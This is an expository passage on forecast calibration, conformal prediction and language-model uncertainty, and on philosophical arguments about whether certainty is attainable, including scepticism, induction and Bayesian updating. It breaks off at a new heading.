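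share of test days with rain − average forecast on those days → 0.

This follows from what a forecast means to the forecaster. Someone who gives rain a 30% probability expects the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus 0.3 to average zero, whatever happened on earlier days. The forecaster therefore expects the errors to behave like winnings from fair bets, whose average approaches zero as the number of bets grows.

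The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs, which may be wrong about the weather. Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper, imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

A coherent forecaster must keep this certainty even after a bad record. Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and for years the temperature is above the median on 80% of days. The forecaster may announce higher medians in future, but must by definition give the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding each new one. Correcting the new medians again for past errors would mean giving two probabilities to the same event. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated,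 however strong the evidence, and that this casts doubt on coherence as a complete standard of rationality. He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, which people use until it stops working well and then change.

The forecaster's expectation is correct if the weather follows a probability model that the forecaster has not ruled out. Suppose the forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, and initially treats all values of that chance as equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.31 after 30 rainy days out of 98. If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, the forecasts settle at 0.3 and are calibrated overall. But if wet days come in runs, it might rain on 60% of the days that follow a wet day, and on those days a forecast of 0.3 is much too low.

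### Weather that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simple version of the argument, which he credits to Oakes and to a reply by Dawid. The forecaster uses a fixed rule to turn past weather into a forecast, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. Each day goes as follows:

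1. The rule produces a forecast.
2. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, the opponent keeps the day dry (0).
3. If the forecast is below 0.5, the opponent makes it rain (1).

It never rains on days with a forecast of 0.5 or more, so those forecasts are too high by at least 0.5. It always rains on the other days, so those forecasts are too low by more than 0.5. Learning from past errors does not help, because the opponent responds to each new forecast.

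A test with a single wide bin can miss this failure. If the forecasts alternate between 0.5 and 0.49, it rains on half the days, so the bin shows almost no error.

In Oakes's own example, the weather is random, and the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For instance, after a forecast of 0.7, the chance of rain is 0.3.

Forecasts change some outcomes, though not the weather. Drivers who hear that a road will probably be congested may take another route. People who want to embarrass a chatbot can also search for questions it answers wrongly with high confidence.

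### How randomising helps

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can escape this trap by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far but, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, cannot see the forecaster's random draw. An opponent who saw each day's forecast before choosing the weather would still win.

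If the forecaster tosses a coin each day and announces 0.45 for heads and 0.55 for tails, the opponent can no longer arrange for rain only on the days with the lower forecast. If it rains on half of all days, it will rain on about half the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are off by only about 0.05. The opponent could make it rain more often, but the forecaster would notice and raise both forecasts.

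*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that this always works. The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", with a fixed number of days and a limited set of permitted forecasts.

First, suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% means the probability was between 65% and 75%. Over enough of these days, the share that are rainy will usually fall within five points of that range, between 60% and 80%. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any known strategy.

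The second step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a game with finitely many options, where the players may randomise, a player who has a good enough reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. This inference is not valid in general. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. It is valid here because the game meets both conditions, so the forecaster has a strategy that works without knowing the rainmaker's.

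Hart's version gives an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days, measured in the same way as ECE. This bound reaches 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have since constructed such strategies. Hart says that many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's result on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

### Calibration without knowledge

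The randomising forecaster in this proof needs only the past outcomes, and no information about clouds or air pressure. Even the lazy forecaster who gave every answer a confidence of 0.74 had to know the overall accuracy. In a later survey, *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra accept that a calibration test cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities.

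Suppose dry and rainy days alternate. Foster and Hart (2023) note that a forecaster who always reports a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day perfectly. Foster and Vohra's survey adds a third forecaster, who reports 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy ones, and so is not calibrated.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 before dry days, 1 before rainy days | 0 | 0 |
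| 0.1 before dry days, 0.9 before rainy days | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster fails the calibration test but is far more useful than the first.

Making the test harder does not solve the problem. Some tests end after a fixed number of days and give a forecaster who reports the true probabilities a guaranteed high chance of passing. Alvaro Sandroni proved that, for every such test, a forecaster who knows how the test works but nothing about the weather can have at least the same guaranteed chance. The proof again uses a minimax theorem.

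Comparing forecasters is more promising. The Brier score ranks the three in the table correctly, but it cannot show that a lone forecaster is good, because nobody knows the best possible score for predicting the weather. Foster and Vohra's survey also describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which cryptographers have long assumed to be impractical. So a forecaster with limited computing power can find it hard to hide its ignorance.

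A chatbot could not easily use the randomising strategy, which requires feedback on every outcome, because a chatbot is seldom told whether its answers were right. A low ECE on a test is therefore unlikely to come from this strategy, but it is still weak evidence that a model has much information about the questions.

### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

Dawid's forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but Oakes showed that for any such forecaster, some possible sequence of weather would prove this belief wrong. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, argues that this is a general fault in Bayesian accounts of rationality.

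In one of Belot's examples, a person sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually becomes all 0s. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls the person open-minded if, whatever digits they have seen, some continuations would raise their credence that it does to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An opponent can then keep alternating forever between digits that raise this credence and digits that lower it, so the person never settles on the truth.

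Belot proves that strings with this effect are typical in a sense from topology, which can be described as a game. Two players take turns adding digits to a string, as many as they like each time. A kind of string is typical if the second player can always force the result to be of that kind. By this standard, an open-minded person typically fails, yet under standard Bayesian theorems, the same person must give failure a probability of zero. The same problem arises with calibration for every Bayesian forecaster, open-minded or not.

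One reply is that topology is a poor guide to what people should believe. Simon Huttegger argues that topology and probability are about different things, and that neither need constrain the other. An example in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* supports this. The strings in which the share of 1s settles at one half are topologically atypical, although a fair coin produces such a string with probability 1. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object that Belot's standard itself demands extreme credences about how frequencies behave in the long run.

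Others would change the rules of probability. Adam Elga, and separately Nielsen and Stewart, suggest dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A Bayesian could then give failure a positive probability. Gong and colleagues reply that the credences these proposals allow can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which does not seem modest. Brian Weatherson would instead replace exact credences with imprecise ones.

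Zaffora Blando examines how widespread the problem is. If finitely many digits can settle a question, a Bayesian who rules out no finite string in advance will reach the truth on every string. The same is true when estimating a quantity, such as a temperature, that the digits determine ever more closely. Failure can still be typical for sufficiently complex questions.

The topological argument is the weakest part of Belot's case, because anyone who let topology guide their credences would be badly wrong about coins. But Dawid's difficulty doesn't depend on topology. A coherent forecaster still can't take their own miscalibration seriously, even after years of evidence for it.

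### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that developers can use in practice. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of a probability for one answer.

Suppose a program estimates people's ages from photographs. A developer who wants 90% coverage takes 99 photographs of people whose ages are known and who were not in the training data, then proceeds as follows:

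1. Run the program on each photograph and record its error in years.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 6 years.
4. For a new photograph, report the program's estimate plus or minus 6 years. An estimate of 40 becomes "34 to 46".

The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy it. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. The range contains the true age if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only increase coverage.

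In general, with n examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the error whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With eight examples the rank would be 9, but there are only eight errors, so the method has to report every possible age. At least nine examples are needed to rule out any ages at the 90% target.

The guarantee holds however bad the program is, because poor estimates produce a large cut-off and therefore a wide range. Someone who guessed 40 for every photograph would also get 90% coverage, so here too a guarantee of reliability doesn't require knowledge.

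The 90% is an average over both new cases and possible sets of calibration examples. A developer uses only one such set, and the actual coverage with that set may be below 90%. With 99 examples, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so 87% would not be unusual.

### Why each case cannot have its own guarantee

Suppose four-fifths of the people in the photographs are under 50, and the range contains the true age for 97% of these younger people but only 62% of the older ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90, which meets the guarantee, but the 90% figure is not reliable for a 70-year-old.

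The developer could repair this by finding a separate cut-off for each age group, using other information to sort people into groups. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that the stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for every possible photograph is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed coverage for each one would have to give ranges of infinite expected length for almost all of them. This is because the same input almost never occurs twice, so the examples cannot rule out that a particular input behaves quite differently from its neighbours. A method that has to allow for every such possibility can exclude almost nothing.

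Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, with no list of groups fixed in advance. A crude solution is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 1% of the population, and so at most a tenth of that group. The researchers proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. Useful guarantees for groups therefore require someone to choose the groups in advance or to assume something about the data.

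### Sets of answers from a language model

For a language model, the set contains answers instead of a range of numbers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each version several times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and ranks the groups by size.

Suppose half the answers to the question about Australia's capital are Sydney, 30% are Canberra and 20% are Melbourne. The score for this question is the total share of the groups ranked ahead of the right one, which is 0.5. Scores from questions with known answers determine the cut-off, much as the errors in years did. If the cut-off is 0.6, the set for this question contains Sydney and Canberra, but not Melbourne, because 80% of the answers rank ahead of it. (Azizi also adjusts the cut-off for each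 question according to how much the answers vary.)

Unlike the age program's range, which can always grow until it includes the right age, a set built from a model's answers cannot include an answer the model never gave. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 40% of questions, no cut-off can achieve more than 40% coverage. A model that always answers "Sydney" produces a set containing only that wrong answer, and the set's small size looks reassuring, as does agreement in an ensemble whose members share an error.

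The usual guarantee does hold for questions where the right answer is among the samples, if the developer calibrates on questions of that kind. Users cannot tell which questions those are, so Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples will include the right answer. The classifier makes mistakes, and if the right answer is missing for 20% of the questions it selects, coverage on them can be at most 80%. Azizi tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on several sets of questions. Average coverage was 65% on all questions and 74% on those the classifier selected, still well below 90%.

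### When the data shift

If the users of the age program change, the new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose four-fifths of users are now over 50 and coverage within each age group stays the same. Overall coverage falls to 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.62, or about 69%. The program still reports plus or minus 6 years, so its output doesn't show the drop.

The same can happen to a chatbot when people start asking about a new subject, or when its developer updates the model after calibrating it. The developer can restore the guarantee with fresh examples, but it holds only while new questions resemble those examples. Past data can't show that future questions will, which is a form of the problem of induction.

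Foster and Vohra's method works however the data change, as long as the forecaster keeps learning the outcomes, whereas conformal prediction needs no further outcomes after calibration but works only if the data do not change.

### The reference-class problem

Each of these guarantees applies to a group of cases, such as all the days with a forecast of 30% or all the photographs from one population. A user usually wants to know about one answer, which belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem.

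Suppose a chatbot is asked for a child's dose of a drug and gives an answer with a confidence of 0.8. Of all its answers with that confidence, 80% are right, including 70% of those about medicine and 90% of those that consist of a single number. All three figures are correct, and the answer about the dose belongs to all three groups.

The figures do not determine how accurate the chatbot is on medical questions whose answer is a single number. If 30 of 100 medical answers and 10 of 100 single-number answers are wrong, and the two groups have ten answers in common, those ten could all be right or all be wrong.

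Testers could check those ten answers directly, and a narrower group seems more relevant to the user. But ten answers give only a rough estimate, and an even narrower group, such as questions about this drug, might contain one or two. The narrowest group contains only the answer itself, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the user wanted a confidence figure because they did not know which. Multicalibration can calibrate the figures for many overlapping groups at once, but someone still has to choose the groups.

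In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) came close to a solution by setting a much stricter standard of calibration. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet it must agree in the long run, so the values they agree on could count as the correct probabilities. However, these values depend on the information the forecasts use. A program that reads the child's medical record and a chatbot that sees only the question could both meet the standard and give different probabilities that the dose is right.

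## Whether certainty about truth is attainable

Measuring calibration requires someone to know which answers are right, and people usually know this well enough for the purpose. Whether anyone can be certain of it is an older question, and the main arguments that certainty is impossible apply to people as much as to machines.

### Feeling certain, ruling out error, and knowing

"Certain" can describe a person who has no doubt or a person whose evidence rules out every possibility of error. Having no doubt is not enough for knowledge, because the belief must also be true. But knowledge may not require evidence that rules out every possibility of error.

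The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that people are rarely even free from doubt. As Moon explains, Unger compared "certain" with "flat". A flat surface has no bumps at all, so nothing can be flatter, and a powerful microscope shows bumps on even the smoothest stone. Similarly, someone who is certain has no doubt at all, so nobody can be more certain of anything. To be certain that cars exist, a person would have to be as certain of it as anyone could be of their own existence, which Unger found implausible. A common reply is that whether such words apply depends on context, so a doubt that matters in a philosophy seminar may not matter in a car park.

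Unger also held that knowledge requires certainty, which would make knowledge rare too. Ordinary speech counts against this. It sounds fine to say that John knows a politician's party but, being cautious, is a little unsure of it. "I know it for certain" also seems to mean more than "I know it". An argument can therefore rule out certainty without ruling out knowledge, and a reply that defends knowledge can still fail to establish certainty.

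### The regress of reasons

Someone who says that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might cite the film's credits. If asked why the credits are reliable, they might say that the studio checks them, and then they would need a reason to trust the studio. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, recorded how ancient sceptics made an argument out of such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, by Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, gives a modern version, which in outline is:

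1. If a belief is justified, either other beliefs justify it or something else does.
2. Only a belief can justify a belief.
3. So every justified belief belongs to a chain of reasons.
4. Every such chain goes on forever, runs in a circle, or includes a belief with no justification.
5. No chain of any of these kinds can justify a belief.
6. So no belief is justified.

Philosophers call the choice in step 4 Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. The conclusion rules out knowledge as well as certainty.

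Sextus argues that stopping at an assumption does not help, because an opponent has just as much right to assume the opposite. He adds that if assumptions could prove anything, people might as well assume the conclusion they want.

Foundationalists reject step 2. They say that seeing a tomato justifies the belief that a tomato is there, and that seeing is not a belief. For example, people who know the Müller-Lyer illusion see two lines as unequal while believing they are equal. This is a good answer to Sextus, because an opponent looking at the same tomato cannot just as easily see an empty table. But people sometimes see things that are not there, so this reply restores knowledge but not certainty.

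Stricter foundationalists start from how things seem and accept only what follows by logic. On this view, a person who seems to see a tomato cannot be wrong that they seem to see one, even if no tomato is there. That is doubtful, since someone might mistake great discomfort for pain. Baron Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on certainty, gives the example of a person looking at a speckled hen. The person's visual experience contains a definite number of speckles, but the person cannot tell how many just by having the experience. Even if people could be certain of how things seem, very little about the world follows from that by logic.

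René Descartes found a better starting point in "I am thinking, therefore I exist". Not even an all-powerful deceiver could make him wrong about this, because he would have to exist to be deceived. This belief has a strong claim to be certain, but it doesn't establish anything about hands, films or other people. To get further, Descartes argued that God exists and would not let him err about what he perceived clearly and distinctly. Antoine Arnauld objected that the proof of God's existence already relied on clear and distinct perceptions. Reed replies that Descartes could use such perceptions before knowing that they were reliable in general, and was certain of each one while he attended to it. Even if this is right, he was certain of each perception only while he attended to it, unless the proof of God's existence succeeds.

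Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as part of a system, much as the words in a crossword do. Comesaña and Klein describe the usual objection. Suppose a person who is reading and a person who is swimming swap all their beliefs. Each set fits together as well as before, but the person reading now believes they are swimming. Beliefs therefore seem to need support from experience as well as from one another, and many philosophers now combine coherentism with foundationalism. The combination gives a plausible account of knowledge, but it does not provide certainty, because experience can mislead and more than one system of beliefs can fit the same experience.

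A few philosophers, called infinitists, accept an endless chain of reasons and say that the availability of further reasons is enough to justify a belief. They still have to explain how the chain can justify anything if each belief in it needs justification from the next.

The regress is harder to stop for certainty than for knowledge. Reed points out that evidence can make a claim certain only if the evidence is itself certain, which raises the question of what makes the evidence certain.

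### The problem of the criterion

People who want to sort true claims from false ones need a reliable method. To find out which methods are reliable, they need to see which ones produce true claims, and for that they must already have sorted some. The sceptic argues:

1. To know which claims are true, a person must first know that some method of telling is reliable.
2. To know that a method is reliable, a person must first know that some of the claims it produced are true.
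3. Nobody can know each of these things before the other.
4. So nobody knows either.

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) called the problem of the criterion one of the most important and difficult in philosophy, and found every solution unappealing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists three solutions: scepticism, methodism (which starts from a method) and particularism (which starts from particular pieces of knowledge). A methodist might begin with the rule "believe only what the senses support", but the senses do not support that rule.

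Chisholm preferred particularism, which rejects the first premise. A child can know that the milk is cold without any theory of knowledge, and people may trust their senses and memory unless they have a reason not to. Sextus would call this assumption arbitrary, but it is less arbitrary than he suggests because particularists can give up any starting point that conflicts with enough of the others. This also means that none of their starting points is certain.

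Reliabilists also reject the first premise. On their view, a reliable process gives people knowledge whether or not they know that it is reliable, so someone who has never tested their memory can still know what they had for breakfast. The philosopher William Alston examined an odd consequence of this view. Suppose a man tests his eyesight by looking at a hundred objects, forming a belief about each, and then looking again to check it. His eyes pass every time. Alston called this epistemic circularity because the man has to rely on his eyes being reliable to get his premises, even though their reliability is not one of those premises. Alston held that the test can justify its conclusion if the man's eyes are in fact reliable. But a fortune teller could test a crystal ball by looking into it again, and it would pass too. A language model relies on itself in a similar way when it proposes Sydney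 as the capital of Australia and then judges its own answer to be true.

If reliabilism is correct, people whose senses work well know a great deal. But they cannot be certain of what they know, because they have no independent way to check that their senses work well.

### Hume on induction

David Hume's argument, from the eighteenth century, accepts what people observe and what they can deduce from it. It concerns beliefs about what nobody has observed yet, such as the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow:

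1. These beliefs are justified only if people can know that unobserved things resemble observed ones.
2. Logic cannot prove that they do, because nature could change without any contradiction.
3. Experience cannot show that they do, because past experience is a guide to the future only if the future resembles the past.
4. So beliefs about what nobody has observed are not justified.

The argument applies to a chatbot's test results as much as to sunrises, because people use those results to predict how well the chatbot will answer new questions.

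Some philosophers accept that justifying induction by experience is circular but deny that this is a fault. *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer TAG, points out that "P, therefore P" would prove any claim, whereas an inductive argument for induction has to start from evidence. This difference is real, but the same kind of circular argument can also support bad rules. For example, someone who always expects patterns to break could argue that because this policy has failed every time so far, it is about to succeed.

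Hans Reichenbach defended induction on pragmatic grounds. Suppose a person wants to know the long-run share of rainy days and keeps using the share observed so far as an estimate. If the share settles at some value, the estimate will eventually get as close to that value as the person likes. If it never settles, no method can find a value. The person therefore loses nothing by using induction. But many other rules eventually reach the same value, including some that make absurd predictions for the first million days. Reichenbach's defence gives people a reason to use induction but no reason to believe its next prediction, so it restores neither certainty nor knowledge.

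Bayesian predictions from past regularities depend on the prior. The forecaster who began by treating every chance of rain as equally likely can do the same for sunrises. After 1,000 sunrises on 1,000 mornings, the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) gives the next one a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. Another forecaster might instead treat every possible sequence of mornings, with or without a sunrise, as equally likely. Only two sequences of 1,001 mornings begin with 1,000 sunrises, one ending with a sunrise and one without. They are equally likely, so this forecaster still gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 1/2, and would even after a million sunrises. Both forecasters obey Bayes' rule and spread their credence evenly, the first over chances and the second over sequences. But only the first one's prior favours regular patterns, which is the assumption that Hume questioned.

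Induction can still produce knowledge if the reliabilists are right and nature is regular enough. Nobody can check that regularity in advance, and even the first forecaster's probability never reaches 1.

### Sceptical hypotheses

Suppose a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it signals that make it seem to have a body and to live an ordinary life. The sceptic argues:

1. If you are justified in believing that you have hands, you are justified in believing that you are not a handless brain in a vat.
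2. You are not justified in believing that you are not a handless brain in a vat, because everything would seem the same if you were.
3. So you are not justified in believing that you have hands.

Rival explanations can also be ordinary scientific theories. As TAG notes, scientists can test their theories and still be left with several that pass, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Bayes' rule shows why more of the same evidence does not help. If two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the rule multiplies both credences by the same factor. Someone who considered the ordinary world a million times more likely than the vat will still do so whatever they see, but their observations will not have added to the case against the vat.

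Fred Dretske questioned the first premise. In his example, a father at a zoo sees a striped animal in the zebra pen and knows that it is a zebra. But he may not know that it isn't a painted mule, since a painted mule would also have stripes. Defenders of the premise reply that different evidence can justify each belief. For instance, he may know that zoos have little reason to paint mules.

G. E. Moore held up his hands and said that he knew they were there, so he was more entitled to reject the second premise than to accept the conclusion. This is particularism again, and it is a reasonable way to choose between a philosophical premise and an everyday belief, but it does not explain what is wrong with the premise. Comesaña and Klein find it plausible that people need some reason to dismiss the possibility that they are brains in vats before they can treat the sight of their hands as evidence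 of anything.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people can doubt some things only if they don't doubt others, just as a door turns only if its hinges stay in place. A historian who doubts the date of a battle does not also doubt that the earth existed at the time. Reed objects that this shows which beliefs people hold fast to, and that such a belief could still be false. People once held fast to the belief that nobody had been to the moon, which is no longer true. Crispin Wright defends a related view, that people are entitled to accept without evidence that they are not being deceived, because otherwise they could not justify any other belief. That would restore knowledge but not certainty, since people can be entitled to assume something and still be wrong.

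Contextualists say that the standard for "justified", like the standard for "tall", depends on context. A ten-year-old can be tall for their age but not for a basketball player, and a belief can be justified by everyday standards but not by those of a philosophy seminar. This explains why the sceptic's argument seems convincing only while people are thinking about it. But the sceptic says that people have no justification at all for dismissing the possibility that they are brains in vats, so contextualists need a separate argument that people have some. Some contextualists also apply this approach to "certain". Reed replies that certainty was attractive because it meant freedom from doubt in every setting, which a belief that is certain only in relaxed settings lacks.

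### Is it certain that nothing is certain?

The claim "nothing is certain" can be true and well supported without being certain. It cannot be both true and certain, because if it were certain, something would be certain and the claim would be false. An obvious objection is that the claim therefore refutes itself, but this applies only to someone who holds it as certain, and a careful sceptic about certainty will say only that it is true and well supported.

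The objection is more serious for someone who says that no belief is justified, because by their own account they are not justified in believing it. Comesaña and Klein find no formal contradiction even here. A contradiction arises only if committing to a claim also commits a person to saying that belief in it is justified, and the sceptic can suspend judgement about that too. The sceptic can also borrow the premises of the regress argument from other people, who then have to find the mistake in it. TAG still calls such scepticism self-defeating. It is at least useless as advice, because a person who followed it would have no more reason to accept it than to reject it.

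### Logic and mathematics

Mathematical truths could not have been false, but that alone does not entitle someone who believes them to be certain. A child who guesses at random that 7 × 8 = 56, for example, believes something necessarily true but is in no position to be certain of it.

Reed therefore looks at how the person arrived at the belief. If a student's proofs are right nine times in ten, the next one has a 90% chance of being right, even though the theorem, if true, is necessarily true. Longer proofs are more likely to contain an error. A mathematician who has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

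A proof-checking program removes nearly all of this risk. The main remaining doubts are whether the formal statement means what its author intended and whether the axioms are sound. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have very good reasons to trust the usual axioms, but some of those reasons, such as a century of use without a contradiction, are evidence from experience.

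The best candidates for certain beliefs are "I exist" and the simplest logical truths, such as "no claim is both true and false". Anyone who argues against that logical truth has to use logic to do it, though some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, have held that even logic is open to revision. Very few of the questions people ask a chatbot are about truths of this kind.

### Fallibilism and infallibilism

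Fallibilists accept that people can know something even when their evidence leaves some chance of error. Infallibilists say that knowledge requires evidence that guarantees the truth. Most epistemologists are fallibilists, but infallibilists have two good arguments.

One objection to fallibilism is that "I know I have hands, but I might be a handless brain in a vat" sounds like a contradiction. Fallibilists reply that people normally mention a possibility only when it deserves attention, so the sentence is misleading but may still be true.

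The other argument concerns combining pieces of knowledge. Suppose that knowing a claim requires it to have a probability of at least 0.99, and that a person knows 100 independent facts, each with exactly that probability. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the person would know each fact without knowing that all of them are true. Fallibilists must either accept this odd result or drop the idea that a fixed probability is enough for knowledge.

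A larger problem with infallibilism is that it seems to leave people knowing almost nothing. Timothy Williamson avoids this by equating a person's evidence with what they know. Someone who knows that they have hands has that fact as evidence, and it rules out their being a handless brain in a vat. A brain in a vat has less evidence but can't tell. On this view, everything a person knows has a probability of 1 given their evidence. Williamson adds that new evidence can destroy the knowledge and lower the probability, so this is not the lasting certainty that Descartes wanted.

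On either account, people can know who directed *Fight Club*, and someone else could be wrong about it even if everything seemed the same to them. Fallibilism seems the simpler way to describe this.

### Does truth depend on what people care about?

Gordon Seidoh Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* draws a more radical conclusion from the problem of the criterion. Stanislav Krym (2026), in *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, sets out its thesis:

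1. The problem of the criterion makes all knowledge of the truth uncertain.
2. People cope by making assumptions that help them reach their goals.
3. The truth that people can know therefore depends on what they care about.
4. This has large consequences for many of the world's hardest problems.

Krym mostly accepts the first two points and rejects the third. What people care about affects what they know, because it determines where they look and how much detail they learn, but it does not follow that it affects what is true. A film fan is more likely than a football fan to find out who directed *Fight Club*, but the director is Fincher for both of them. Krym also argues that people who start from different assumptions usually reach similar conclusions when they have plenty of the same evidence. Worley could reply that they agree because evolution gave them similar goals.

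A false belief can also be useful. A hiker who believes that every snake in the area is deadly may be safer for it, even if most of the snakes are harmless. TAG argues more generally that someone who separates usefulness from truth, and defines truth as a match between a claim and the world, will find it hard to show that truth depends on what anyone cares about.

The third point is more plausible as a claim about which statements people come to accept, and Worley writes that the truth "will still be there". But Krym already grants something close to that. In *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, Worley thanks Krym but reports no change of mind.

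The winning essay, *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental* by Jimmy, accepts that truth is grounded in care but argues that if we can't be sure of our criterion of truth, we also can't be sure which uncertainties are irreducible. Calling a dispute fundamentally uncertain may then be an excuse to stop investigating it. Worley welcomed this point and agreed that fundamental uncertainty rarely determines a decision.

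### Why a credence of 1 cannot change

In terms of credence, being certain of a hypothesis H means that P(H) = 1. The credence in its denial is then 0, so for any evidence E that the person considers possible,

P(E) = P(E | H) × 1 + P(E | not H) × 0 = P(E | H).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 1 / P(E) = 1.

No evidence can lower the credence, however strongly it counts against H. The same reasoning shows that a credence of 0 can never rise.

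Suppose one person has a credence of 1 that a stamp is in a yellow case rather than a white one, and another has a credence of 0.999. Four independent witnesses, each right nine times in ten, say it is in the white case. Each report divides the odds on yellow by 9, so the second person's odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 0.15 to 1, a credence of 0.13. The first person's credence stays at 1, and would even after a thousand witnesses. Belkoniene and Vollet describe a similar attitude in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty. Someone who is certain that there is an ink bottle on the desk, and sees their hand pass through it, concludes that their senses are deceiving them.

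Under Cromwell's rule, only logical truths get a credence of 1, and only their denials get a credence of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule is sound for everyday claims, but nobody can always follow it. For example, the probability that a fair coin tossed forever always lands heads is 0, even though that outcome is logically possible.

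### Learning from uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule itself conflicts with Cromwell's. A person who learns E by Bayes' rule gives E a credence of 1 from then on, so if E was a misreading, no later evidence can correct it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis accepted that probabilities need a certain starting point and held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Richard Jeffrey disagreed, saying that "it's probabilities all the way down". His view is called radical probabilism, and it needs a way to learn from evidence that is itself uncertain. Jeffrey's rule is

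new P(A) = P(A | B) × new P(B) + P(A | not B) × new P(not B),

where the conditional probabilities are the old ones.

Suppose a test strip tends to turn blue when water contains lead. The probability of lead is 0.9 if the strip is blue and 0.1 if it is not. Before the test, a householder gives blue a credence of 0.25, so the credence in lead is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30. The light is poor, but the strip looks blue, and the householder's credence in blue rises to 0.7. Jeffrey's rule gives

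0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

In daylight the strip looks more like green, and the credence in blue drops to 0.2. The credence in lead then falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the householder had used Bayes' rule in the poor light and treated "the strip is blue" as certain, the credence in lead would have risen to 0.9, and the householder could not have corrected the mistake after seeing the strip in daylight.

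The rule assumes that the look of the strip changes the householder's credence in lead only by changing the credence in blue. It also doesn't explain why the new credence in blue should be 0.7. The physicist E. T. Jaynes dismissed the rule as an improvisation. A Bayesian can get the same result by being certain of something weaker, "the strip looks blue to me". If that appearance is seven times as likely with a blue strip as with any other, the odds on blue rise from 1:3 to 7:3, a credence of 0.7. Whether to use Jeffrey's rule therefore depends partly on the foundationalists' question of whether people can be wrong about how things seem to them.

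### When the answer key is wrong

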